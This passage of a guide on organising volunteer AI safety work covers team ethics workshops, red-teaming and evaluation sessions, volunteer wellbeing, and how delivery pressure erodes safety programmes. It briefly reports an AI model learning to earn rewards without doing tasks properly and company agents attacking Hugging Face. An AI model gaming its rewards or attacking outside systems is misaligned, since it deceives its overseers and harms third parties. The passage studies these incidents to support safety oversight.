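Google has a programme that trains whole teams. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, point out that a course may change one engineer's mind, but the team usually decides what to build. An engineer who comes back worried may not know how to raise her concerns. Her teammates may share her doubts, each assuming that the others don't.

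The workshops are usually for teams at an early stage, when plans are still easy to change. They have four steps:

1. In **reflection**, the team describes the values behind its work and looks for places where its plans conflict with them.
2. In **expansion**, facilitators present a story set five or ten years ahead, written for that team's technology. Members argue opposing sides, consider the people affected and use a list of harms to think of what could go wrong.
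3. In **evaluation**, facilitators introduce moral theories in outline, as different ways to approach a problem. The team then tries to agree on how to settle a conflict between values.
4. In **action**, the team turns its conclusions into objectives that can go into the product's requirements or the team's own goals.

The refund team, for example, might value both speed and accuracy. In the second step, someone playing a customer could describe how a fast refund went to her ex-husband. The team might then add a requirement that the agent ask a person before it pays any card the customer hasn't used for a year, so that the rule doesn't depend on anyone remembering the workshop.

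Lange and colleagues report over 50 workshops in one passage and over 40 in another. They argue for the method but leave measuring its effects to other work, so the count shows only that many teams took part. The facilitators have academic training in ethics or have worked on ethics in industry, so the full workshop would be hard for a new volunteer to run. But any training session could borrow the fourth step and end with one change that the team is willing to write down.

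### Workshops for software teams

Security researchers have done more to follow teams after a workshop. *Interventions for Long Term Software Security* describes an early trial in which Weir, Becker and colleagues gave three development teams about six hours of workshops over three months. The teams played a game about choosing security measures, identified threats to their own product and met again for monthly follow-ups. The facilitator was not a security expert and spent about 15 hours on each team.

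| | Staff hours | Changes after the workshops | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, at a company of about 50 people | 58 | Began checking outside software components for known weaknesses, fixing customer permissions and studying common vulnerabilities | The component checks continued, but the study sessions had stopped |
| Team B, a tiny non-profit that trains young people | 24 | Secured its laptops and began assessing threats at the start of a project | New students did a threat exercise, and code reviews covered security |
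| Team C, at a large multinational | 44 | Communicated better, with no identifiable change to the product or process | No interview |

Team A had been looking for security problems in its own code. During the workshops, it realised that its customers competed with one another, so one might try to see another's data. An AI team could similarly discover that the person most likely to misuse its product is an ordinary user with a motive nobody had considered.

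Team A's study sessions show a risk of regular training. Each session produced a list of problems, but the team had no time to deal with them, so it stopped holding the sessions. The component check lasted, probably because it was part of the process for building the software and didn't depend on anyone's enthusiasm.

The evidence from Weir and colleagues is too weak to prove, as they claim, that such workshops can bring long-term improvements in security. They studied three teams with no comparison group, and the members reported their own progress. Only the leaders of Teams A and B gave interviews after a year, and nobody measured whether the software had become safer.

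#### A larger trial, led by the teams' own staff

Weir, Becker and Blair (2022), in *Incorporating Software Security*, tried a revised version with 88 developers in eight organisations. It took about five hours, usually in one day, with two monthly follow-ups. This time the workshops were run by people from each organisation who had received one or two hours of training.

Participants first played the game, in which they had too few resources to defend against everything and had to choose. They then listed threats to their own product by answering the question "Who might do what bad thing to whom?" Each person had three red and three black stickers to vote for the most likely threats and the most damaging ones. In the last workshop, small groups worked out how dealing with each main threat would benefit the business.

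The researchers interviewed some participants before the workshops and again about three months later. Two of the eight groups assessed threats before the workshops, and six did so afterwards. Four groups also became much better at involving product managers in security decisions, and two others improved less. One web development company began offering its clients gold, silver and bronze levels of security, which made the cost of each easier to discuss.

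Groups that knew least about security gained most from the workshops. The four groups whose workshops were led by a line manager rose by an average of three levels on a five-level scale of how well they involved product managers, compared with half a level for the two led by a developer. With so few groups, something else about them could explain the gap. But a manager can put the team's conclusions into its plan, which an ordinary developer often cannot. A safety programme could ask the manager to help lead the session and still let each engineer decide whether to come.

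The ratings involved a lot of judgement. The two researchers who scored the interviews initially agreed only slightly across a longer list of activities. After they discussed their differences and rescored the interviews, their agreement on threat assessment and product managers was substantial. Like the first trial, this one had no comparison group and did not test whether the products became more secure. *A Passion for Security* (Weir, Becker and Blair, 2021) describes the same eight-organisation trial, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

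None of these teams was testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour, but the trials suggest that engineers can list plausible threats to their own product with very little instruction, which makes the exercise a good first session. An experienced evaluator should still review the list, because Weir and colleagues could not check whether the developers' assessments were complete or accurate.

### Red-teaming sessions for part-time testers

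A red-teaming volunteer needs a narrower task than Google's general request to test Bard. Each volunteer can pick a subject from the threats that got the most votes in the first workshop.

A two-hour session might begin with 15 minutes on the product and the rules, including what testers must not do. Volunteers could then test for an hour, write up their results for 25 minutes, and spend the last 20 minutes comparing them. Each report needs to include the version of the agent, what the tester tried, what the agent did and who could be harmed as a result. It should be detailed enough for a stranger to repeat the attempt.

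Testers should work on a separate copy of the product that holds no real customer data and cannot move real money. The organiser has to arrange this access before the session, because volunteers who spend their first evening requesting permissions may not come back.

#### Choosing who tests

Madaio and colleagues found that lessons on adversarial testing, or red-teaming, tended to teach people how to do it and paid less attention to who should take part and why. Testers' backgrounds affect which faults they notice. A payments engineer may look for ways to steal a refund, while someone from customer support may know that bereaved relatives often write in about a dead person's account. A company that invites only engineers, however skilled, could miss the second problem.

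Some tests are unsuitable for volunteers. Checking whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, for example, requires expert knowledge and strict control over the results. A volunteer programme can leave such work to specialists and concentrate on the everyday products that specialists don't have time to test.

#### Finding faults that somebody will repair

A dramatic demonstration of faults may not change how a team works. Weir and colleagues describe an earlier study by Türpe and others, in which 37 people on a large project had one workshop and one session where a specialist consultant attacked their software. The results were disappointing, mainly because the consultant pointed out problems but offered few solutions.

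In a study by Poller and others, consultants challenged about 15 developers over the security of their product and taught them about its problems. Security still got little attention, because the team was under pressure to add features and its normal way of working left no room for security work. Before a red-teaming session, a named person should therefore agree to receive the findings. If that person can't fix anything that month, it may be better to postpone the session than to hand them a list they will ignore.

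Team A also tried a form of secret red-teaming, in which one developer acted as a saboteur and slipped security faults into the code to see whether reviewers would notice. The saboteur disliked the role. Colleagues later accused someone of sabotage over an honest mistake, and the embarrassment helped to end the game. Volunteers should test products with the team's knowledge, and organisers should never make a colleague's competence the target.

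### Volunteers' wellbeing

In interviews for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), 11 of 26 practitioners said they did their responsible AI work outside their official job. A few interviewees described stress related to the work. The sample is small and the interviews are several years old, and they don't show whether volunteers felt more stress than people with official roles.

Red-teaming can also be distressing. A volunteer who tests whether a chatbot will produce threats or descriptions of abuse may have to read them when it does, and repeated tests could mean reading a hundred versions. Engineers who have never done this work may not know how they will react, and someone with personal experience of threats or abuse may find even one example too much.

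The precautions below are suggestions, and their effect on volunteers is untested here:

- The invitation should name the kind of material testers may see, and the sign-up form should let them exclude subjects without giving a reason.
- New volunteers should start with faults such as misdirected refunds. Agreeing to red-team a payments product is not agreement to read about violence.
- Anyone should be able to stop halfway through. It helps if another task is ready, so that leaving the test doesn't mean leaving the room.
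- Software can filter or blur results so that people see only the examples they need to judge.
- The organiser should limit how long anyone spends on distressing material and check on them a few days later, as well as on the day.
- Volunteers need a counsellor or other trained person with whom they may discuss confidential work. A secrecy rule could otherwise stop them from telling even their families what upset them.

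A company should keep the worst material away from volunteers. Some of it, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to create or possess in many countries, even for a test. Work involving such material needs legal advice and specialists who get regular support.

Attendance is a poor guide to how people are coping. A conscientious volunteer may keep coming because she thinks nobody else will do the work. Sharing out difficult subjects and setting an end date for each person's turn would make it easier for her to stop.

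### Evaluation in four steps

Evaluation is easier to fit around another job because an engineer can leave a test half finished and return to it the following week. It also breaks into four steps that different people can do.

#### Write a task

A task needs a starting situation, a request and a rule for scoring the result. Ruth could invent a customer with two saved cards, one of which belongs to the customer's ex-husband. The customer asks for a refund on a kettle. The agent passes if it refunds the card used to buy the kettle or asks a person for help, and it fails if it refunds the other card.

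Before adding the test, Ruth should ask a colleague to score three or four sample results using only her written rule. If the colleague's scores differ from hers, the rule is unclear. She should also write an easy case in which the agent should pay the refund immediately. Otherwise, an agent that referred every refund request to a person would get a perfect score but be useless to customers.

#### Check the scoring

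Companies often use software, including other language models, to score results because there are too many for people to read. A volunteer can check whether the scores are right. Suppose the agent attempts the task 200 times and fails ten times. If the scorer catches only two of the failures and raises no false alarms, it is correct in 192 of the 200 cases, or 96 per cent, but a scorer that passed every attempt would be correct in 95 per cent.

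The overall percentage doesn't show that the scorer missed eight of the ten failures. Ruth could read a random 30 of the results it passed, but there is about a one in four chance that the sample would include none of the eight. She should also give the scorer ten results she knows are failures and count how many it catches.

#### Review transcripts

A transcript is the full record of a run, including the request, the agent's replies and any actions it took. Reading it can reveal that a score is misleading. The agent may have refunded the correct card only because it always picks the first one on the list, so a small change to the account would make it fail. Or it may have failed because the test database was down, which isn't evidence of how well it handles refunds.

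A volunteer who spends ten minutes on each short transcript could read about a dozen in a session. She should read some transcripts that passed as well as those that failed, and write one sentence on what caused each result. If six failures have the same cause, they need only one repair.

#### Reproduce a surprising result

AI systems can respond differently to the same request, so a fault may not reappear when someone repeats the request. If a system makes a mistake in one run out of ten, the chance that ten new runs will all be free of it is about 35 per cent. With 30 runs, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. A volunteer who sees no failure in ten attempts therefore can't conclude that the first report was wrong.

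She should repeat the test with the same version and settings and a new test account, and record how many attempts failed. If the fault returns, she can change one thing at a time, such as the order of the cards, to find out what triggers it. "Three failures in 30 runs, and none when the customer has only one card" is far more useful to Anil than "the agent sometimes pays the wrong person".

#### Which steps still need people

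AI systems can now do much of the work in all four steps. A language model can draft variations of Ruth's task, score the results against her rule and sort transcripts by likely cause, and ordinary software can run the test hundreds of times overnight. Volunteers can then get more done in two hours a week and skip some of the dullest parts.

People still have to decide what the company should count as a failure and how much harm it would do. GPT-4o, for example, overrated the severity of the generic stories in Nahar and colleagues' study. A newer model might do better, but someone would have to compare its scores with human ones to find out. A model may also overlook the same things as the agent it is judging, especially if both come from the same developer.

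A person should decide whether to release the agent, because someone must answer for that choice if the agent still misdirects one refund in a thousand. A volunteer can supply evidence for the decision, but the company shouldn't ask her to make it.

### How programmes lose their members

Good tasks may not keep people if the programme around them is weak. OWASP's *Four Approaches to Security Champions Programs* compares four unnamed companies, three of which failed:

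- The first company wanted to show progress to its stakeholders. It labelled employees as champions and produced plenty of checklists, but gave the champions no training, time or budget.
- The second company ran some training and offered recognition such as certificates. Its developers were already overloaded and got no practical help between courses, so fewer and fewer took part until the programme became inactive.
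- The third company started well, with events, awards and learning materials. It relied on a few enthusiasts, and when they left, nobody had written down how the programme worked or how to replace them. A later attempt to restart it also had trouble keeping people.
- The fourth company chose champions for their interest, trained beginners and experienced members separately, and let them build tools and organise events. It had levels of responsibility and tracked results such as the number of vulnerabilities found. The programme survived when people left because it had a standard way of working.

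OWASP gives no figures for any of the companies, and the fourth did so many things differently that it is impossible to tell which mattered. The other three are more useful to an organiser because they failed at different points. The first company gave people a title but no work. The second trained people but gave them no support afterwards. The third attracted people with its work, but too much of what they needed to know was known only to a few members.

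The second and third programmes declined despite offering certificates and awards. An organiser whose volunteer numbers are falling should check whether volunteers have a next task, and someone to help with it, before offering more awards.

### A volunteer's first month

At two hours a week, Ruth has eight hours in her first month. In the plan below, she spends them trying all three kinds of work on the same product. This proposal combines the lessons above, and a company could test it against its existing introduction.

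| Week | What Ruth does | What the organiser arranges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a short guide, then lists possible harms with two teammates and votes on the most important | A working test account and a facilitator |
| 2 | Watches Piotr test the agent for 20 minutes, then looks for one of the harms herself | A person who has agreed to receive her findings |
| 3 | Turns a fault, or something she feared would go wrong, into a repeatable test | A colleague to check her scoring rule |
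| 4 | Reruns the test, reads a few transcripts and discusses what to do next | News of what Anil has decided about the fault |

Ruth starts with her own product because she already understands it and can see the results. She doesn't need to find a fault in the second week. If her attempts fail, she can still write a test to check whether later versions are as good.

The discussion in week four should take about 20 minutes and give the volunteer a real chance to leave. Piotr could ask which of the three kinds of work she liked best, whether her manager had kept the two hours free, and whether anything she saw had bothered her. If she enjoyed red-teaming but found transcripts tedious, she could join the next session and leave the evaluation shifts to others. Her test and notes should be in the team's shared files so that the next volunteer can find them if she stops.

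If Ruth stays, she could bring problems to a monthly meeting, as the software teams did at their follow-ups. She could also spend 20 minutes of her fifth week showing a newcomer how she wrote her test. Teaching it would reveal any steps she had forgotten to write down, and a second person would then know how to run the test.

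## When safety work competes with delivery dates

By her fifth week in the programme, Ruth has taught a newcomer to run her test of the refund agent, so two people can now check each new version. In the week before a release, both may be too busy finishing the product to test it. The programme's sessions are easy to drop because they are voluntary, while missing a delivery date can hurt an engineer's career at a company that rewards shipping.

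### Why product work usually comes first

Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, more than 120 mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in papers from both 2019 and 2025, so the growth of dedicated safety jobs has not ended it. The count measures how often researchers heard about the problem, mostly in interviews, rather than what share of companies have it or how many hours they lose. Several studies may also have drawn on the same few companies.

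The review also reports that, because safety work has low priority, anyone checking for bias or privacy problems has to fit in around the timetable and budget that product teams and model developers set. Practitioners in two recent studies said they had time only for surface-level checks. Companies often assign software engineers and data scientists to core model development first, and leaders frequently push back when safety work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups find it even harder to make room for safety work because they may not survive a slow release.

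Two earlier studies in the review help to explain why this puts people off. Rakova and colleagues (2021) and Madaio and colleagues (2020), who studied fairness checklists, both found practitioners frustrated by a lack of time, staff or support. In eight of the reviewed studies, including Rakova's, practitioners said that colleagues chose other work because it had more resources. People in several studies, including the checklist study, feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise.

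These problems could reinforce one another. If a team has too little time to test properly, its results will be thin, and capable engineers who see them will have less reason to join. With fewer people, the next round of testing will be weaker still. A more enthusiastic invitation may bring in a few new volunteers, but they will soon run into the same shortage of time.

### Champions who lacked support

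*Security Champions Without Support* (Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues, 2023) follows an attempt to appoint security champions at a large e-commerce company with five software development teams. The researchers assessed the teams using OWASP SAMM, a published model for rating how far an organisation has adopted secure practices, and held 15 interviews with champions and developers.

Adoption of secure practices varied widely between the teams. The champions differed in their knowledge of security and commitment to the role, but they agreed that the company's security experts and management gave them too little support. Sasse and colleagues concluded that appointing champions isn't enough to change how developers work without commitment from the whole organisation, including access to resources.

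That conclusion is plausible, but the study can't establish it. If all the champions lacked support, that doesn't explain why some teams adopted more secure practices than others. The champions' own knowledge and commitment, or the kind of software each team built, may explain more of that difference. Poor support could still have held back all five teams, but showing this would require comparing them with similar teams whose champions had proper backing. The champions also described support as they perceived it, and a champion whose team has changed little has a reason to blame management.

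Support from a company's own experts matters partly because outsiders may not know its rules. In *Caring Not Scaring*, Menges, Hielscher and colleagues (2023) evaluated a workshop that trained apprentices as security champions. The workshop influenced their behaviour, but the external experts who taught it gave some outdated or incorrect information, and some of their advice contradicted company policy. An AI company that hires a consultant to train its volunteers should have one of its own specialists check the material first.

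Management support mostly means time and money. The organiser in the OWASP case study named these as the biggest concerns at the start and found it hard to persuade management to invest. Conference slides from the security company cryptovision (2025) list similar problems that champions can face: missing management support, conflicting responsibilities and lack of time. The slides are a practitioner's warning and give no figures on how often each problem occurs.

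### How a launch empties the programme

Suppose 40 volunteers each promise four hours a week, which gives the programme 160 hours a week. Shortly before a big launch, when there is most to test, three quarters of them withdraw to help finish the product. That leaves ten volunteers and 40 hours a week.

The table adds invented figures for demand over a ten-week cycle. The programme needs 120 hours of testing in an ordinary week and 200 in each of the two weeks before the launch.

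| | Each of 8 ordinary weeks | Each of 2 launch weeks | Ten-week total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours needed | 120 | 200 | 1,360 |
| Hours supplied | 160 | 40 | 1,360 |

Over the ten weeks, volunteers supply exactly as many hours as the company needs. A quarterly report would show a fully staffed programme, even though the volunteers could do only a fifth of the testing required before the launch.

Ordinary absences are much less of a problem than launches, which take people away at the same time. If each volunteer independently missed one session in four, between 25 and 35 of the 40 would turn up in about 19 weeks out of 20, and they would rarely supply less than 100 hours. Recruiting from teams with different release dates would therefore make the programme more reliable, even with the same number of volunteers.

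Volunteers could also use their spare hours in ordinary weeks to prepare for a launch by writing tests and checking the scoring, but they can't test the final version until it exists. Even if this preparation halved the work in each launch week to 100 hours, volunteers would have only 40 hours available, leaving 60 hours of work undone.

### Four ways to protect the hours

A company can reserve volunteers' hours and pay for them from a safety budget, reduce what their teams must deliver, put volunteers on a rota, or move some engineers to safety work full-time. None of the studies above compared these remedies, so the comparison below relies on arithmetic and inference.

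#### Reserved hours charged to a budget

Under this arrangement, the safety programme pays Ruth's team for the four hours she spends testing each week. With forty volunteers, the programme would pay for 160 hours a week, the equivalent of four full-time engineers. Her manager can put the money towards a contractor or a new hire, so he has less reason to resent her absence. The payments also record how much testing the company is buying.

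The payment is least useful just before a launch, because a contractor can't learn how the refund agent works in a week. Ruth's manager may prefer to give up the payment and keep her. To prevent that, the company could deduct her four hours from the team's recorded capacity whether or not she attends, so that he can't increase it by keeping her back.

#### Reduced delivery targets

If the company has 400 engineers working 40 hours a week, the volunteers' 160 hours are only 1 per cent of the total, but some teams lose more than others. A team of ten with three volunteers loses 12 of its 400 hours, or 3 per cent. The company should therefore reduce each team's target by the hours its members volunteer.

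The team has to lower its delivery target before it promises anyone a date. If Ruth's manager has already told customers that the agent will be ready on Friday, a lower internal target won't help him. Even a realistic plan can slip when a supplier is late or a feature proves difficult, and the obvious way to find more time is then to cut the hours set aside for testing.

#### A rota

A rota can move hours to the weeks that need them. In the example, 30 volunteers could work four hours in each ordinary week, which gives the 120 hours required. The other ten could skip those weeks and each spend one full week on testing before the launch. Five of them working in each launch week would provide the 200 hours required. Over the whole cycle, the 30 would give 32 hours each and the other ten would give 40.

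Joining the rota can be voluntary, but an engineer who accepts a week has to turn up or find a replacement. She also needs to come from a team that isn't launching that week. If the whole company is working towards one release, the rota will fail too.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's most urgent alerts go to people on call in its research teams as well as its safety and security teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the flagged activity themselves if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This gives researchers, whose main work is something else, a safety duty that they can't drop in a busy week.

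#### Full-time transfer

Five engineers transferred for the two launch weeks would also provide 200 hours a week. They would have no features to finish, so nobody could call them back for an afternoon without reversing a formal decision. They could also take on work that doesn't divide into four-hour pieces, such as rebuilding the environment where the company tests its agents.

Replacing all the volunteers with a few full-time testers would limit the knowledge to those few people. Forty part-time testers can each take testing habits back to their own team, while a handful of full-time ones may lose touch with the products they used to build. A transfer can still be voluntary if the company asks who would like to move.

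When one product team is launching, a rota of volunteers from other teams is probably the best place to start, with lower targets for the teams that lend them. If all the teams are launching at once, none has hours to spare, so management has to postpone something or transfer people.

### Shorter testing at OpenAI

Full-time testers can run out of time too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers for safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the newer o3 model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who called the change "reckless".

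These articles all repeat the same Financial Times story, so they don't corroborate one another. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That could be true even if the figures for testing time are right, because the number of days spent on testing is a poor measure of how much testing was done. For example, a test that took a person a month in 2023 might run overnight in 2025.

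Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One source quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* said testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. A few days of automated testing might have caught these, but only if somebody had already written tests for them.

The Decoder's account of which tests OpenAI ran is more informative than the number of days spent testing. OpenAI had committed to checking whether someone could misuse specially trained versions of its models, for example to develop a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also objected to the company testing "checkpoints", which are versions of a model that is still being developed. OpenAI replied that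 these were nearly identical to the final versions. A published list of the tests OpenAI ran on each version, with the results, would have done more to settle the argument than either side's general description.

In 2024, OpenAI reportedly invited staff to a party for the launch of GPT-4o before its safety team had run the tests. Windows Central quotes a source as saying, "We basically failed at the process." Sending invitations before testing adds to the pressure to keep a launch date, because a tester who finds a serious fault then has to persuade the company to cancel the party as well as the release.

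Volunteers have even less chance than specialists of influencing a launch when testing time is this short. If testers get five days with the final model, an engineer who volunteers four hours a week can spend only four hours testing it. She would do better to write tests in the months before, so that full-time staff could run them as soon as the model is ready.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

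OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reportedly did this as part of a "streamlining" process (Dent, 2026).

OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two accounts partly agree. The Financial Times had also said that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity. The newspaper did not withdraw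 its report, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

The disagreement is mainly about whether a team still exists when its subjects have separate leaders. OpenAI's arrangement may give each subject a stronger expert. It may also make dangers that fall between two subjects harder to notice, though a single head of safety could guard against that. Neither account shows that a delivery date caused the change.

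Several leaders also left OpenAI around this time. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists Heidecke as one of them. He had defended the shorter testing the year before. Departures and reorganisations can leave volunteers sending findings to somebody who no longer handles them. After each one, the organiser of a voluntary programme should check that every kind of fault still has a named person to receive reports of it.

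In its August statement, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Safety work can therefore take priority over delivery, at least after a serious incident. By then, the decision was up to the company's leaders rather than volunteers.

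### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Anthropic began reassigning about 150 product engineers before its July 2026 disclosures about Claude. Anthropic says that in early April its security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. It gave three reasons: its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that its older monitoring wasn't built for, and new infrastructure was appearing faster than a security team of fixed size could protect it.

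Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria for returning to their previous work. The changes included blocking outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters by default and cutting the number of accounts with permanent access to customer data.

Anthropic's post and the news reports describe management reassigning engineers, and the post does not mention asking for volunteers. Some of the engineers may have been glad to go, but the work didn't depend on their willingness.

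Volunteering would have struggled here partly because of the scale of the work. In a 40-hour week, 150 engineers supply 6,000 hours, and matching that would take 1,500 volunteers giving four hours each. Even then, part-time helpers would find it hard to replace infrastructure that the whole company uses, because the work has to happen in a set order and mistakes could shut down other teams. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that many of its safety goals need large efforts coordinated across the company's departments.

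Management also paused new features, which volunteers can't do. This removed much of the work that would have competed for the engineers' time. An engineer who volunteers for security while her team's deadlines stay the same has to do two jobs or let her colleagues down. The exit criteria helped too, because they tied the end of the reassignment to finishing the work, whereas a volunteer may leave whenever she wants.

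Anthropic doesn't appear to have tried volunteers first, so the case doesn't show that they would have failed. It does show that a large, directed effort can miss important areas. The company admits that the work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and the incidents it disclosed in July happened during an outside evaluation. Volunteers choosing their own targets might or might not have looked there. A company could reassign engineers to the dangers it has already identified and ask volunteers to look for what the plan leaves out.

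### Whether safety work saves time later

When a manager worries about a delivery date, advocates often reply that safety work saves time in the end. Deng and colleagues describe a broader version of this argument, in which responsible AI protects a company's reputation, keeps customers' trust and reduces legal costs. Many practitioners use it to persuade leaders to pay for the work.

Events at both companies show that dealing with problems late can be disruptive. OpenAI said its new security requirements had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research". By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff and software were struggling to check new training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practises) as fast as the company produced them. In April it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of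 the environments in use for faults and reinstated them only after repairing them.

In February, Anthropic noticed a model learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly, and went back to a version from before the behaviour appeared. It lost three days of training. Catching the fault early may still have saved time, because finding it at the end of the run could have meant losing far more.

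But these cases don't show that more safety work would have saved time overall. Nobody knows how many hours it would have taken to prevent the April freeze, or whether extra checks would have found the faults that led to it. Anthropic had been building tools to monitor for such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it still needed the freeze. Companies are also more likely to remember a fault that delayed them by a month than a week of tests that found nothing.

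Those forgotten tests matter because testing saves time overall only if it prevents serious faults often enough. Suppose testing takes 100 hours per release, and a serious fault that reaches customers takes 1,000 hours to fix. If testing prevents such a fault in one release out of five, 20 releases need 2,000 hours of testing and save 4,000 hours of repairs. If it prevents one in 20, the same 2,000 hours save only 1,000, but someone who looked only at the release with the fault would conclude that testing saved 900 hours.

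A company could get better evidence by reserving testing hours for a random half of its teams. For a year, it would record all the time each team's product took, including testing, false alarms, delays, repairs after release and customer support. If the total were lower for the teams with reserved hours, testing would have saved time.

The experiment would need many releases. If one release in 20 has a serious fault, a group of 20 would have only about one serious fault, and luck would decide the result. The company could also count the smaller repairs that teams make late in development, which are more common. Those would give a clearer answer about everyday faults, but the company might learn little from them about rare disasters.

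Even a clear saving for the company might not persuade Ruth's manager. His team would spend the 100 hours before the release, while much of the saving could go to customer support or the legal department. He would have more reason to agree if the company gave his team credit for the hours saved elsewhere, or at least moved the team's deadline.

Some tests will never save time, such as a check for a dangerous ability that the model turns out not to have. Deng and colleagues report concerns that arguments based on profit lead to surface-level compliance, and that some companies adopt ethical practices only when these suit the business. An advocate who promises to save time gives a manager grounds to cancel the sessions as soon as they take more time than they save. It would be safer to tell Ruth's manager how many hours the testing will take and whom a fault could hurt, and to mention saved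 time only as a possible benefit.

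## Measuring whether recruitment worked

A manager who gives up two of Ruth's hours every week will eventually ask what the company got for them. Attendance is the easiest result to report, but many people may attend without producing anything useful.

### From invitation to repair

An organiser can follow a programme through five counts:

- Invited: every engineer who received the invitation. The organiser should save this list before anyone replies, because uptake is a share of it.
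- Attended: everyone who took part at least once.
- Returned: everyone still taking part after a stated time, such as those who came to a session in the sixth month.
- Completed useful work: everyone who produced something a colleague could use, such as a repeatable test or a clear record of attacks that failed.
- Changed the product: everyone whose work led a product team to repair a fault, restrict a feature or add a check before release.

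The organiser should count useful work from everyone who attended, even those who came only once, because a one-time attendee may still find the worst fault of the year.

In an invented example, a company sends each of two invitations to 200 randomly chosen engineers. One offers a £50 voucher for a first session, and the other describes a fault in the engineer's own product.

| | Voucher | Fault in own product |
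|---|---|---|
| Invited | 200 | 200 |
| Attended | 80 | 50 |
| Active in the sixth month | 8 | 20 |
| Completed useful work | 14 | 24 |
| Changed the product | 3 | 7 |

The invitation with a voucher has the higher uptake, at 40 per cent against 25. But only 10 per cent of the people it attracted are still active after six months, compared with 40 per cent of those who accepted the other invitation. An organiser who measured only attendance at the first session would therefore choose the wrong invitation.

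Real programmes lose people between these stages too. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), large firms gave randomly chosen staff a licence for Microsoft's AI assistant, and in an average week 38 per cent of those staff used it for work. Attendance records can also include people who paid no attention, like many of the employees in the San Diego phishing study.

Even people who engage may not improve. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports an experiment at a large company in which some employees who fell for a phishing email saw a voluntary training page. Of the participants with this training, 801 clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 without it. The researchers concluded that delivering training this way might make people more susceptible.

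In a series for the industry group SAFECode on champion programmes, Asthana and Ifland suggest tracking how often the same kind of vulnerability recurs and whether developers ask champions fewer basic questions. The second measure is ambiguous, because developers who ask fewer questions may have learned the answers or given up asking.

### Separating the programme's effect from the volunteers' ability

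If volunteers report more serious faults than their colleagues do, the difference may be a selection effect. A company could remove this effect by choosing participants at random, but then the programme would no longer be voluntary.

A randomised encouragement design avoids this problem. The company chooses at random who gets a particular invitation, and everyone remains free to join. For example, a company with 400 engineers could send 200 of them a personal invitation from a colleague and the other 200 an ordinary email. Over the next six months, it would count every serious fault reported by any of the 400, whether or not that engineer joined and however they found the fault.

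| | Personal invitation | Ordinary email |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 200 | 200 |
| Took part | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) |
| Serious faults reported | 100 | 88 |
| Average per engineer | 0.50 | 0.44 |

If the 60 participants in the first group reported 58 of its 100 faults, they averaged 0.97 each. The 140 engineers who did not take part reported the other 42, or 0.30 each. The difference of 0.67 faults per person combines the programme's effect with the volunteers' existing ability.

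Inviting engineers at random makes it possible to separate the two. Some of the 400 engineers would join after either message, some only after a personal invitation, and some after neither. Random assignment puts roughly the same share of each kind in both groups. The ordinary email drew 10 per cent, so about 10 per cent would join after either message. The personal invitation drew 30 per cent, so about 20 per cent would join only if invited personally. The remaining 70 per cent or so would not join after either.

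Let A be the average number of faults reported by engineers who join anyway, and S the average for those who always stay away. Let P be the average for the persuadable engineers when they don't take part, and E the number that taking part adds. The group averages are then:

> Personal invitation: 0.10 × A + 0.20 × (P + E) + 0.70 × S = 0.50
>
> Ordinary email: 0.10 × A + 0.20 × P + 0.70 × S = 0.44

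Subtracting the second line from the first removes A, P and S, and leaves 0.20 × E = 0.06. Dividing by 0.20 gives E = 0.30. In general:

> Effect on those persuaded = difference in average outcome ÷ difference in uptake

The personal invitation produced 40 extra participants and 12 extra faults, or 0.30 extra faults per extra participant. Imbens and Angrist (1994) named this ratio the local average treatment effect. It is less than half of the 0.67 from comparing participants with everyone else.

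The undivided difference of 0.06 is also useful to an organiser deciding whether to send more personal invitations, since she can expect another 200 to yield about 12 additional serious faults. The 0.30 is more relevant if she wants to know whether a session is worth an engineer's time.

#### A similar experiment with software developers

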